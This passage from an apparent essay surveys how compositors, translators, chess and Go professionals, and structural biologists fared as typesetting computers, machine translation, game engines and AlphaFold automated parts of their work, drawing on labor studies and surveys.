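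Hochwald had expected the printers to be more nostalgic. They missed using their old skills, but they were proud of having learned the new equipment, and some enjoyed wearing ordinary clothes to work. They worried most about whether the guarantee would survive the end of the contract in 1984, and it did. Hochwald concludes that the worst break with the past was having nothing to do all day, rather than losing their skills. In the old composing room, the printers had socialized and argued about politics and the union. The new one was quieter, and people had petty squabbles. A printer who showed her the space where the Linotypes had stood called the smaller room "symbolic of our reduced role in production".

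For the work itself, these interviews probably make the outcome look better than it was for the whole group, because Hochwald met the printers who had stayed. Those who could not bear the new composing room could take the bonus and leave. The outcome for pay is less doubtful, because the contract kept the printers on their existing wage scale, with automatic cost-of-living increases.

It did nothing for people entering the trade. New York newspapers had taken no apprentices since the 1960s, and the youngest printer Hochwald met was 42. The computers created new jobs, but typists could do many of them because the computers had ordinary typewriter keyboards. Outside the newspapers, women filled most of the typing jobs, which were badly paid and had no union. Freeman calls the protection of the older printers a magnificent achievement, but points out that they had traded away the next generation's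 jobs.

London's newspaper workers got no such deal. In January 1986 Rupert Murdoch's company News International moved its four national papers to a new plant at Wapping, in east London, where it had secretly prepared to print without the old workforce. About 5,500 workers, including the compositors, went on strike, and the company dismissed them. Members of the electricians' union helped run the plant, and the strike failed after about a year.

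Neither the New York nor the London compositors could make their skill necessary for computer typesetting. The New York union was powerful in both waves of automation, but in the 1890s the newspaper market was growing and its members had a skill that employers wanted for the new machine. By the 1970s readership and advertising were falling, and employers no longer needed the skill. Bargaining could still decide who bore the burden of the change, and much of it fell on the publishers in New York and on the workers at Wapping.

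### How long paste-up lasted

Paste-up was the main adjacent role, and it used part of the old craft, since fitting columns onto a page takes care and a good eye. Hochwald found printers still doing it in the 1980s, but they already knew about pagination, software that would let editors arrange whole pages on a screen. Pagination replaced paste-up at most newspapers by the end of the 1990s. The union in Detroit still represented 130 compositors when it settled a long dispute with the city's two newspapers late in that decade, according to its parent union, the CWA. However, the papers had kept its members locked out since February 1997.

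Paste-up therefore gave newspaper printers about twenty more years of work. The men Hochwald interviewed were about 55 on average when they won their guarantee, so it could last them until they retired. An apprentice of 20 would have had to find another trade at around 40.

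## Translators since machine translation became good

Many translators have moved into post-editing, where they correct a machine's translation instead of translating from scratch. This role is comparable to paste-up. It depends on the machine making mistakes, so it could shrink as the machine improves.

### The work before and after 2016

Until about 2016, most professional translators wrote their translations themselves, usually in their native language, and looked up technical terms. Computer-assisted translation (CAT) tools stored earlier translations and suggested them when a similar sentence came up. A second translator often revised the result. Most freelancers charged by the word, and agencies paid less for sentences that the tools had suggestions for.

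Google released its translation app in 2010, but the translations were often clumsy. Neural machine translation, which learns from huge numbers of translated sentences and writes much more fluently, arrived in 2016. Generative AI tools such as ChatGPT followed in 2022. By 2025, machines were involved in more than half of the professional translation work covered by the *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (ELIS Research, 2025). Google Translate now handles about a trillion words a month (Colliander, *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, 2026).

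In *The Landscape for Linguists in 2026* (2026), the UK's Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL) tells its members that machines probably no longer do badly in a growing number of non-European languages. It names Arabic and Chinese among the languages in which machine translation has improved faster than expected. Translators used to consider non-European languages a weakness of machine translation.

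### What a post-editor does

A post-editor receives the original text and the machine's translation, usually side by side and divided into sentences. They read both versions of each sentence and keep the translation, correct it or write a new one. They also check that names and technical terms are consistent throughout.

Suppose a machine translates the instruction "Do not stop taking this medicine before asking your doctor" in a patient leaflet as "Stop taking this medicine and ask your doctor." The translation reads well, so only someone who compares it with the original will notice the mistake. Experts quoted by Colliander warn that the more natural the machine's text sounds, the harder it is to find the errors that matter. A translator has to understand a sentence before writing anything, whereas a post-editor starts from one that already looks finished.

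The best figures on pay come from Belgium, where *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025) collected answers from 176 freelancers in the summer of 2024. The table gives average rates in euros per word of the original text. Each average is based on 5 to 30 translators, and the rates are now more than two years old.

| Languages | Translation for a direct client | Translation for an agency | Post-editing for an agency |
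|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Dutch to French | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| English to Dutch | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| French to Dutch | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

An agency paid about €90 per 1,000 words for translation from English into French and €50 for post-editing. A post-editor had to edit 80 percent more words in the same time to earn as much as a translator. Most agencies also took computer-assisted translation (CAT) discounts off the post-editing rate, and some expected translators to check certain sentences without pay.

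Most of these freelancers thought they should be paid by the hour for post-editing, because the quality of the machine's output varies so much. Agencies nearly always paid by the word, so when the machine translation was bad, the editor had to work longer for the same pay. Only 21 percent of those who did post-editing for agencies were satisfied with what they earned from it, compared with 33 percent for agency translation and 67 percent for translation for direct clients.

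Agencies had barely changed their rates for ordinary translation since 2018, so inflation had reduced what those rates were worth. Translators' pay fell more when agencies offered them post-editing jobs instead of translation jobs.

In Autor and Thompson's theory, pay holds up as long as the remaining work still needs an expert, and a post-editor needs to know both languages about as well as a translator does. Pay still fell, possibly because each text now takes fewer hours and demand has not grown enough to fill the rest of the translator's week. Another possible reason is that buyers don't recognize the expertise involved. Belgian translators complained that agencies assume post-editing is quick and easy, even when it isn't. The 2026 Financial Times article *How AI has de-skilled translation* describes how agencies moved subtitlers to post-editing and cut their pay.

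### Jobs and earnings

*Lost in Translation* (Llanos-Paredes and Frey, 2025), the broadest study of translators' jobs, compared 695 local labor markets in the United States after 2010. It found that translator employment did worse where people used Google Translate more.

A simple comparison of places could mislead because, for example, a city with many immigrants might both use Google Translate a lot and hire many interpreters. The study therefore uses an instrumental variable, something that affects how much people use the app but can affect translators' jobs only through that use. It also includes placebo tests, which look for the same pattern where machine translation could not have caused it. The result held up under both methods. Demand for workers who knew Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French or German also fell.

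In an essay about the study, Frey puts the effect at about 28,000 fewer translator jobs between 2010 and 2023. This is the gap between the actual number of jobs and the estimated number without machine translation, so it doesn't mean that 28,000 people were dismissed. The Financial Times article similarly reports that growth in the number of interpreters and translators almost stopped around 2010, and that their pay began to fall relative to the economy-wide average. More recently, the number itself has fallen.

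Freelance websites record every job, so studies of them can date the damage more precisely. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?* looks at Google's switch to neural translation, which covered some languages and not others. The number of translation jobs on one large site dropped considerably for the languages it covered, and the drop was larger for standardized texts than for creative ones.

*AI and Jobs* (2023) uses difference-in-differences to compare how freelance translators' earnings changed after ChatGPT's release with how earnings changed for similar freelancers in construction design, a field where ChatGPT was much less useful. In the matched sample of 2,276 workers, translators took fewer translation jobs after the release, and their earnings from those jobs fell by 29.7 percent relative to the comparison group.

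That figure covers only the first months of ChatGPT and only one website, so it can't distinguish translators who found better work elsewhere from those who found none. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that freelance web developers, by contrast, completed more work and earned more after ChatGPT was released. It also reports that when Google Translate improved, translators' earnings fell without much change in prices. Translators lost work first, and the lower rates for post-editing then reduced their earnings further.

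### Figures that held up

Some people read the evidence more optimistically. Michigan Public (2024) carried a report that jobs for translators in the United States had held up even though machine translation had been good for years. Frey himself notes that the American translation industry's revenue grew while machine translation held back employment.

*AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026) reports a talk by Peng Tianyang, the head of a translation school in Beijing, who cited a 2026 industry report. The value of the Chinese translation industry's output fell in 2025, but about 6.87 million people worked in translation, and that number was growing by 0.9 percent a year. Peng thought the fall was no cause for despair, because the statistics leave out technology companies that sell AI translation.

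These figures and the gloomier studies can both be correct. Llanos-Paredes and Frey estimated slower growth, which is compatible with a rising total. Much of the trillion words a month is probably text that nobody would have paid a person to translate, and money spent on machine translation can go to the company that provides it. Many translators are freelancers, and one who has lost half their work still counts as one translator in a headcount. Statistics also often put translators and interpreters together, so growth in interpreting can hide a decline in translation.

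Tax records covering the same translators from before 2016 onward, including those who later left the profession, could settle most of this. They would show whether translators' incomes fell and whether those who left earned more or less in their next job. Agencies' invoices could show whether paid human work grew along with the total volume of translation. Until someone publishes such data, the studies with comparison groups deserve more weight than the headcounts, since they at least estimate what would have happened without machine translation.

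### What translators report

Surveys are more up to date than the employment studies, but they leave out people who have stopped translating, and worried translators may be more likely to answer.

The 2025 European survey received replies from 654 independent professionals, most of them in Europe and nearly a quarter in France. Almost one in four was considering giving up freelance work. *Lost in compensation* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025) adds that fewer than half of respondents thought freelance translation was a viable long-term career. Among those with less than two years' experience, that share had fallen from 69 to 41 percent in a year. According to Lara Translate, a company that sells machine translation, the 2026 edition found that 41 percent of freelance translators saw a financially sustainable future, down from 64 percent three years earlier.

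*Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) reports a survey of the members of Quebec's professional association of translators, conducted in November and December 2025. Of about 2,750 members, 499 started the questionnaire and 175 finished it. Nearly four in five respondents had more than ten years' experience, and most translated from English into French, a language pair that machines handle well. Twenty-nine percent said AI was making them think of leaving the profession, 53 percent said it was not, and the rest were undecided.

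Other surveys are less bleak. In a quick CIOL poll in early 2026, 42 percent of respondents were pessimistic about the year ahead, but most were optimistic or neutral, and some were fully booked. The Brussels Times' *More than a third of translators see their turnover decline* reports that, among 114 members of the Belgian association, turnover in 2024 rose for about a third, fell for about a third and stayed the same for about a third. Only a third of those with falling turnover blamed AI. A 2024 European survey of about 600 people found that around 70 percent had stable or rising rates.

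The more hopeful results on income describe 2024, and incomes may have changed quickly since. In a July 2026 discussion titled *Poll* on the translators' site ProZ, one translator reported earning nearly the usual amount in 2025, followed by a 67 to 75 percent drop in monthly income from January 2026. Another said their income had more than halved. People with bad news have more reason to post in such a discussion, so it can't show how common these losses are.

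### Who kept the old work

Translators have kept more of the old work where mistakes have serious consequences or style matters. Peng said that no reputable publisher would print an unedited machine translation. Legal and medical translation are the most common specialties among the Belgian freelancers. Working for direct clients also helps translators keep the old work, since these clients rarely ask for post-editing. Of the Belgian post-editors who gave details, 16 percent did post-editing for direct clients, while 80 percent did it for agencies.

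Interpreting, or translating live speech, has held up better than written translation. The 2025 European survey cites outside research finding that companies focused on voice services were thriving, and CIOL says AI is far from reliable enough for high-stakes interpreting. But 虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), which follows four Chinese translators, estimates that cheap AI subtitles have helped cut interpreting jobs by at least 20 percent.

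One of the four, Anna, owns a small translation company. In 2017 she could charge 350 to 500 yuan per thousand characters for high-end written work. Rates are now generally 150 to 200 yuan or less, though these are for typical rather than high-end work. Her company's annual income halved during the pandemic, to between 300,000 and 400,000 yuan. She then concentrated on medical translation and interpreting, and the company's income has recovered to between 600,000 and 700,000 yuan.

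### Who moved and who left

Most of the Quebec translators who answered a survey agreed that their work was shifting toward post-editing. In a 2024 survey of 381 members of the UK's Institute of Translation and Interpreting, post-editing made up about 24 percent of the work on average, and nearly a fifth of respondents did it more than half the time. Translators who did more of it were less satisfied on seven measures, including general wellbeing and the fairness of their pay (ITI 2026). For many of them, it is a substitute for work they would rather have. Some Belgian freelancers refuse it as boring or harmful to the profession, but only translators with enough other work can do so.

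However, the amount of post-editing did not predict whether the British translators intended to stay. Thirty of them wrote that they were considering leaving, mainly because of too little work and low rates, according to ITI. Translators may tolerate duller work more readily than a shortage of work.

Nobody seems to have counted how many translators left or what they earned afterwards. Many more translators think about leaving than actually leave. The Chinese article describes two who changed careers. Xia Tian now works on regulatory compliance for a drug company and translates on the side for at least 250 yuan per thousand characters, which brings in 110,000 to 160,000 yuan a year. Tianyi, who had a gift for interpreting, took a job in customer experience and regrets giving up the dream. The largest announced cut is in Canada, where the federal Translation Bureau plans to lay off a quarter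 of its staff by 2030, according to Bowker and Rodrigues.

Newcomers are worse off than translators with established clients. Beginners used to learn on simple, low-paid texts, and machines now translate most of those. In China, clients want translators with years of experience, which beginners can no longer get, and the simplest work pays as little as 30 or 40 yuan per thousand characters. In Quebec, the degrees that lead to certification require a work placement, but of the 48 translators there who could supervise a student, 13 were no longer willing to and another 10 were less willing than before. The Middlebury Institute in Monterey, one of the best-known translation schools in the world, will close its in-person graduate programs in 2027.

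### Whether post-editing is shrinking

As machine translation improves, post-editors gain texts that once needed a human translator, but they lose others because clients will use more machine translations unchecked. Like proof digestion in mathematics, post-editing can last only while people want something that the machine does not yet provide.

As machine translation improves, post-editing should disappear first from texts where mistakes cost little, such as routine product descriptions. Suppose an editor charges $50 to check 1,000 words and finds every mistake, and each mistake left in would cost the client $20. If the machine makes five mistakes, the editor saves the client $100 and is worth hiring. If a better machine makes only one, the editor saves the client $20, and the client will stop paying even though the reading takes just as long. A hospital would still pay if that one mistake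 could cost it $1,000.

Many clients have already stopped paying for a human to check the translation. According to the industry report that Peng cited, Chinese companies now deliver nearly 30 percent of their translation jobs with no human involved and about 40 percent with post-editing. Colliander writes that more and more clients are considering doing without a human. In the 2025 survey, European language companies said that AI had hurt them by reducing the work clients sent them or by pushing down post-editing rates.

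The pressure on the price of post-editing is better documented than any fall in its total volume, which has not been proven. The Chinese shares cover a single year, and post-editing could still be growing by replacing ordinary translation, even as it loses its simplest jobs to unchecked machine output.

CIOL sees growing demand for linguists in other roles, such as advising companies on foreign cultures, managing the risks of AI translation, writing and teaching. One marketing translator it quotes says the work is turning into "a risk management job", because AI's errors are hard for anyone else to detect. CIOL gives no figures for how many people these roles employ or what they pay. Post-editing became common only after 2016, so it has been widespread for about half as long as paste-up was.

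## Chess and Go professionals since machines became stronger

Chess and Go still have professionals, although machines have been better at both games for years, because spectators want to see people play. By contrast, someone who needs a translation may not care whether a person wrote it.

### When machines became stronger

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by 3½ points to 2½. The best humans could compete for a few more years. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls drawing two matches in 2003 against programs that ran on commercially available machines. In 2006 a program on an ordinary computer beat the next champion, Vladimir Kramnik, and nobody has staged a major match between a human and a program since. According to TechSpot, the free chess program Stockfish now has a rating of about 3650, nearly 800 points above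 Magnus Carlsen's peak. Ratings for programs and people are only roughly comparable, but if they are taken at face value, Carlsen at his best would score about one point in a hundred games against Stockfish.

Go players had less time to adjust. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, by four games to one. In May 2017 a newer version beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in all three games.

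### Why people still watch

After Kasparov's defeat, many people predicted that the public would lose interest in chess. Others replied that people still hold footraces although cars are faster. Kasparov rejects this comparison because cars do not help anyone run faster, but computers have changed how people play chess.

The public stayed interested in chess. Stafford writes in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that more people play than ever and that the world championship draws a larger audience than before. Dutykh notes that the largest chess website passed 250 million accounts in 2026. That count can include duplicate and abandoned accounts. Engines have their own tournaments, but few people follow them. Wilkenfeld reports in The New Atlantis that in November 2018 the chess world watched Carlsen defend his title in London while much stronger engines played each other online.

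Häggström (2026), in *On chess and mathematics*, explains this by saying that fans enjoy seeing a grandmaster react to an unexpected sacrifice and imagining what the player is thinking. Häggström, a mathematician and a strong club player, doubts that this appeal will help mathematics, which society pays for mainly because it is useful.

Engines may have made chess better to watch. The economist Tyler Cowen argues on the blog Marginal Revolution (2023) that chess had little suspense for most viewers until broadcasts began to show a computer's assessment of each position. A viewer who can't judge the position can now see at once that a player has made a mistake.

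Machines completely took over finding the best move, which had looked like the core task of a chess professional. But professionals sell contests between people, and tournaments ban engines during play.

### Training, preparation and cheating

Every serious player uses an engine away from the board. Professionals use engines to look for new ideas in the opening, the first phase of the game, and Häggström describes how these ideas spread from grandmasters to weaker players. According to Dutykh, Carlsen credits AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, with making him "a very different player in terms of style". Opponents used to go over a game together afterwards, but many now just check the engine's evaluation.

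Databases and engines have helped young players improve faster. Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster at 15 in 1958, and nobody did so younger until 1991. By 2010, Kasparov had counted twenty more cases of players becoming grandmasters younger than Fischer had. Top players also make fewer mistakes than they once did. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) notes that 75 percent of the games in the first world championship match, in 1886, had a winner, compared with less than 25 percent of the slow games in Carlsen's five title matches. Much of that change probably came before engines.

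Coaches lost part of their work to chess computers. *Training with AI Competing Against Humans* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) uses the fact that these computers reached different places at different times to estimate their effect on players. The computers improved people's play by substituting for scarce human training partners, but players who trained with them did not learn to exploit typical human mistakes. Kasparov thought that a child with an engine no longer needed a professional trainer from an early age, which helped countries with few coaches. One of his examples was Carlsen, from Norway, whom Kasparov himself was coaching when Carlsen was 19. So engines seem to have replaced practice partners and early teachers more than coaches of the best players, though this evidence doesn't show what happened to coaches' incomes.

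Cheating is the main new problem. Anyone with a phone can now get better moves than the world champion's. Online sites try to catch cheats with software that calculates from a player's moves how likely it is that the player had help. Häggström judges that cheating is worse than it was but still fairly contained, though nobody can count the cheats who aren't caught.

### How many people can live from chess

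Very few people earn a good living from playing. Häggström repeats a common estimate that fewer than a hundred players have a decent income from prizes and appearance fees, and adds that several thousand more get by on prizes, writing and coaching. These numbers are hearsay, but the prize money makes them believable. The leading online tour of 2022 offered just over $1.5 million in total, according to a statement published by FIDE, the international chess federation. Even if that were shared equally among 50 players, which prizes never are, each would get about $30,000.

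Some grandmasters also earn money by streaming their games. This income depends on the popularity of chess, which engines did not harm. Players rarely publish how much they earn from streaming.

Engines are probably not why chess pays so badly. In the late 1990s, when a teammate urged Häggström to work harder at chess, he replied that only mathematics gave him a good salary. According to Kasparov, many professionals were moving to poker by 2010 because it paid better. The chess profession was never large and has survived, but there is no reliable count from before 1997 to show whether it has grown or shrunk.

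### How professional Go changed after 2016

The best evidence on how professionals responded to a stronger machine comes from Go. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. It covered only the first 60 moves of each game, where people seem to learn most from AI.

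To measure the quality of a professional's move, the researchers had KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, choose a move in the same position and estimate the chance of winning after each of the two moves. The score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 55 percent chance of winning and the professional's gives 52 percent, the professional's move scores 97.

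They measured novelty by finding the first move at which a game departed from every earlier game in the database. If the first nine moves had occurred before in the same order but the first ten had not, move 10 is the novel move, and the game scores 60 minus 10, or 50. An earlier departure gives a higher score.

The quality of professional Go players' moves had barely changed in 66 years, but it rose sharply after 2016. Novelty had tended to fall as players tried more and more openings, and it also rose sharply after 2016. Before AlphaGo, a novel move scored about 0.61 points lower than a familiar one. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by about 0.60 points and novel moves by about 1.11, which narrowed the gap to about 0.10 points. These gains are small for a single move, but they can add up because each player makes thirty of the first sixty moves.

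Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether players had simply memorized the program's moves. When they excluded the roughly 40 percent of professionals' moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest still showed a similar improvement. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose, although by then almost every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before. Professionals also responded better just after an opponent had departed from the program's preferred line. Finally, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the database, as if they had been played before 2016, so that copied ideas would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

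Memorization therefore can't be the whole explanation. The study provides weaker evidence about cause, because it compares the years before and after AlphaGo without a comparison group of professionals who lacked access to the programs. But the jump came after such a long flat period that another cause seems unlikely.

Although professionals were playing better, not all of them still found the work worthwhile. After losing to AlphaGo, Lee Sedol said that "AlphaGo made me realize that I must study Go more", but he retired in November 2019, aged 36. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world, he would not be at the top, because there was now an opponent that nobody could beat. He could still have earned money from tournaments, but winning them meant less to him. AI may not have been his only reason for retiring, because he was also in a dispute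 with the Korean Go association over membership fees.

### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess shows what happens to the game when engines can't be kept out. Players have days or weeks to choose each move at home, where organizers can't stop them from using engines, so the rules allow it.

For a long time, the better player in correspondence chess could still win. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship, in the 1960s, with twelve more wins than losses. Jon Edwards had nine more wins than losses in a North American event in 1996, when engines were too weak to matter much. Edwards won the 32nd world championship, which ran from June 2020 to October 2022, with two wins and 14 draws. *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, a post on Chess.com, records that 119 of the 136 games in that final were draws and that one player lost 13 of the other 17.

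Edwards (2023), in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, writes that his new ideas and long-term plans were "computer checked but human inspired", and denies that he won because he had the best computers. In an earlier game, for example, engines favored a line that won a pawn but led to a drawn endgame. Edwards saw further, chose a different rook move and won.

Edwards is gloomier in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), where he admits that one of his two wins in the final came from a clerical error. He blames the new neural-network engines, which had replaced the older kind within about two years. Against Sergey Osipov, he tried to lure a black pawn forward one square at a time, a plan too slow for the engines to detect. The pawn's first step took 37 moves. Edwards believed he could force the next one, but that would have taken more than fifty moves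 without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules make a draw, so he tried another plan, and the game still ended in a draw.

The next final began in 2022 with 17 players. In November 2023, after 55 draws, a member of a computer chess forum predicted that the only win might come from someone miscopying the engine's move (*ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, 2023). One of the players, Aleksandr Dronov, died during the tournament, and the organizers awarded his ten unfinished games to his opponents. According to Häggström, the other 126 games were all drawn, so those ten opponents tied for the title.

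People still enter correspondence tournaments, and the international federation has discussed a new tiebreaker to encourage more competitive play. But Häggström considers correspondence chess dead in spirit. Because it was mainly a hobby, its players lost very little income, though they did lose an interesting contest.

### Teams of people and engines

Kasparov responded to Deep Blue by suggesting that people and engines play together. In June 1998 he and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, in which each used a computer. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess. The match with computers ended 3–3, because the machines had removed Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

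Later tournaments allowed any combination of people and engines, and players called the mixed teams centaurs. In a 2005 event, these teams did better than the strongest engines playing alone. The winners were two American amateurs with three computers, who beat teams led by grandmasters. Kasparov thought the amateurs won because they directed their machines better.

The advantage, while it lasted, came from several small tasks. A person could tell the engine when to spend longer on a move, run several engines and look more closely where they disagreed, and choose between moves that the engines rated equal. Little of this required a grandmaster. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared how the same people did in ordinary tournaments, in centaur tournaments and in tournaments where they only chose and adjusted an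 engine. The study drew on 3,281 competitions, according to the Stockholm School of Economics' *Artificial intelligence both substitutes and complements human capabilities*. Some people were consistently better at working with engines, but this ability was unrelated, or even negatively related, to their skill at ordinary chess.

The size of the centaurs' advantage depends on the measure. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a 2013 analysis by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, used a newer engine to judge games from eight centaur tournaments held between 2005 and 2008. Centaurs produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with the newer engine's choices. But their average error was slightly larger than that of engines from the same period.

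In late 2013 Cowen, an optimist about centaurs (humans playing with engines), wrote in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* that the best centaurs had been stronger than engines alone in ninety-minute games around 2008, but that this might no longer be true. People still helped when they had a day for each move.

Tournament results put the end of the advantage of centaurs (humans playing with engines) slightly later. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports on an event that Nickel directed, with 30 participants and ninety minutes per player plus a little extra per move. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs led engines playing alone by 53.5 points to 42.5, and The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) confirms that a human-led team won. But one private engine on powerful hardware had already scored evenly against the centaurs it played,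 with four wins, four losses and 22 draws. People could also make a team's play worse. In one game, a player trusted several engines that rated a position as drawn, and missed a winning queen move that his opponent had noticed.

In the spring of 2017 an engine called Zor won a similar tournament, and the best centaur came third. A participant called Ozymandias calculated performance ratings after 20 rounds and posted them in a forum discussion, *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*. Zor had 2600, and the three best centaurs that had played nearly every round had between 2587 and 2589, a negligible gap. In another discussion, *$20,000 ICUC*, Ozymandias still thought that centaurs were slightly better, but called the choice "more a question of style than one of strength". The ratings are a player's own calculations, but they fit the tournament result.

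Centaurs therefore had a useful advantage for roughly a decade, from about 2005 until some time between 2014 and 2017. Even then, this advantage did not give chess professionals a new living. The 2014 tournament offered $20,000 in total prizes, and its participants kept their regular jobs and played in the evenings or at lunchtime.

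## Structural biologists after AlphaFold

Chess professionals kept earning a living because the public likes to watch people play. Structural biologists, who study the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, had no such audience when DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 largely solved their field's best-known problem in 2020.

Experimenters determined protein shapes in the laboratory, and method builders wrote software to predict them. AlphaFold automated the method builders' core task, while the experimenters have so far carried on much as before.

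### Finding a protein's shape

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a particular shape, or structure, which affects what the protein does in a cell and which drugs can act on it. HIV, for example, needs a certain protein to copy itself. Once researchers knew the protein's structure, they could design drugs that fit into it and block it.

Biologists can read the order of a protein's amino acids cheaply from DNA, but its structure is much harder to find. Determining one structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). In the most common method, x-ray crystallography, researchers grow crystals of the protein, fire x-rays at them and work out the structure from the resulting pattern. In cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), they take pictures of frozen molecules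 with an instrument that costs millions of dollars. Since the 1970s, experimenters have determined about 130,000 different structures, which cover less than 0.1 percent of known proteins.

Method builders wanted to predict a protein's structure from the order of its amino acids alone. Since 1994 they have tested their programs every two years in a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Entrants predict structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published. The main score, from 0 to 100, is roughly the percentage of the protein that the program got right. A random prediction scores about 20, and the judges treated a score of 90 as equal in accuracy to an experimental structure.

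Until 2016, the winners of CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, rarely averaged more than 40 out of 100. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 nearly 90 in 2020. *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (AlQuraishi, 2020) reports that AlphaFold 2 made the best prediction for 88 of the 97 targets. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who builds prediction methods himself, had not expected such accuracy until the late 2020s.

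In July 2021 DeepMind released the program's code and a free database of 365,000 predicted structures, including almost every human protein. A year later the database held more than 200 million.

### The experimenters

Researchers who want to publish a new structure must deposit it in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Hill and Stein counted deposits from 2017 to early 2024, after removing batches of near-identical structures and work on the Covid virus. Deposits stayed level or rose slightly after AlphaFold's release in July 2021, which suggests that it did not replace experiments. For over 60 percent of the latest deposits, experimenters had collected the data after the release, so they were not just finishing old projects. *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* also published papers on experimental structures at about the same rate as before.

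Experimenters as a whole also did not shift to proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly. AlphaFold gives each prediction a confidence score out of 100, and the average score for the proteins they chose to study fell by only about one point. However, Hill and Stein cite Qian (2026), which found that within narrow classes of protein, researchers did move away from those AlphaFold predicts very well.

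AlphaFold has made part of the experimenters' work easier. Most crystallographers use a shortcut called molecular replacement, in which they start from the known structure of a similar protein and adjust it to fit their x-ray data. Before AlphaFold, they used it about 40 percentage points less often for proteins with no close relative in the archive than for other proteins. By early 2024, the gap had shrunk to less than 10 points because researchers could start from a prediction instead. When they used the shortcut on proteins with no close relative and reported their starting model, the model came from AlphaFold more than half the time.

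AlQuraishi predicted this benefit in 2020, but he also expected programs like AlphaFold to start undercutting crystallography after three to five years, as biologists came to trust the predictions. The count of deposits ends a little over three years after he wrote, which is too early to rule this out. Deposits also measure output rather than jobs. Hill and Stein point out that scientists, many of them with tenure, may keep solving structures because they are trained to do it, even if the new structures add little.

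AlQuraishi was more hopeful about cryo-EM, which produced 22 percent of the structures in Hill and Stein's sample. Its users increasingly study complexes of several proteins, and AlphaFold can supply the details of the individual proteins. But cryo-EM had already improved greatly in the 2010s, so its growth is not simply a response to AlphaFold.

### The Innovation Growth Lab study

A study from the Innovation Growth Lab suggests a much larger benefit to experimenters. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, analyzed about five million papers, patents, clinical articles and protein structures. They traced the papers that cited three central AlphaFold papers, directly or through other papers. They compared researchers who built on AlphaFold with others in structural biology with similar earlier careers. They also looked at people who had adopted other recent advances in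 the field, some involving AI and some not.

Researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49 percent higher than the comparison group's, a bigger difference than for any other advance. Their structures were less like those already in the archive but showed less fine detail. The number of papers they published rose by only 2.5 percent.

AlphaFold probably did not cause most of that 45 percent. If a third of experimenters had increased their output by 45 percent, the rest had not changed theirs, and both groups had started at the same rate, total deposits would have risen by 15 percent. Hill and Stein found no increase that large. The most productive laboratories may have been the first to adopt AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson concede that they cannot rule this out, and that counting citations as use probably overstates how much people used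 the program.

Google DeepMind also supported the study, although the Innovation Growth Lab says it kept full control of the method and the report. Google DeepMind (2025) describes the result as an increase that researchers see when they use AlphaFold, which sounds more like cause and effect than the study can support.

Yu (2026) compared structural biologists with other life scientists and found no change in the number of papers the structural biologists published. Citations to their new projects rose by 10 percent, but the gap between highly cited and less cited researchers widened, and the highly cited were twice as likely to use AlphaFold successfully. By contrast, Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025), in *AI-qualizing Science*, found that researchers at lower-ranked universities benefited, measured by their share of papers in top journals. Both findings could be true, because a lower-ranked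 university can employ highly cited people.

Young scientists entering the field may have had a harder time. Yu reports that after AlphaFold 2, papers on protein structure had lead authors with more years of experience on average, perhaps because fewer young scientists entered the field or because those who did found it harder to lead a project. Fortune (2025) reports that many graduate programs in biology now teach AlphaFold as a standard method.

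These studies show that experimental work continued for several years. None of them measures jobs or pay, which would be stronger evidence of what happened to the profession.

### The method builders

The researchers who developed methods for predicting protein structures were a small group. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), AlQuraishi estimated that there were perhaps a few hundred of them, in dozens of academic groups. DeepMind beat them that year with a team of about ten. AlQuraishi noted the irony that people who had bet their careers on making crystallographers obsolete were "now worried about getting obsoleted ourselves".

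According to AlQuraishi, his colleagues at first feared that DeepMind had found a brilliant idea they had all missed. They were relieved to learn that its ideas were close to their own, and then played down the result by crediting Google's money. AlQuraishi thought the junior researchers among them would have to consider whether to stay in the field. He expected some to join industrial laboratories and others to remain at universities but choose problems that DeepMind was not working on.

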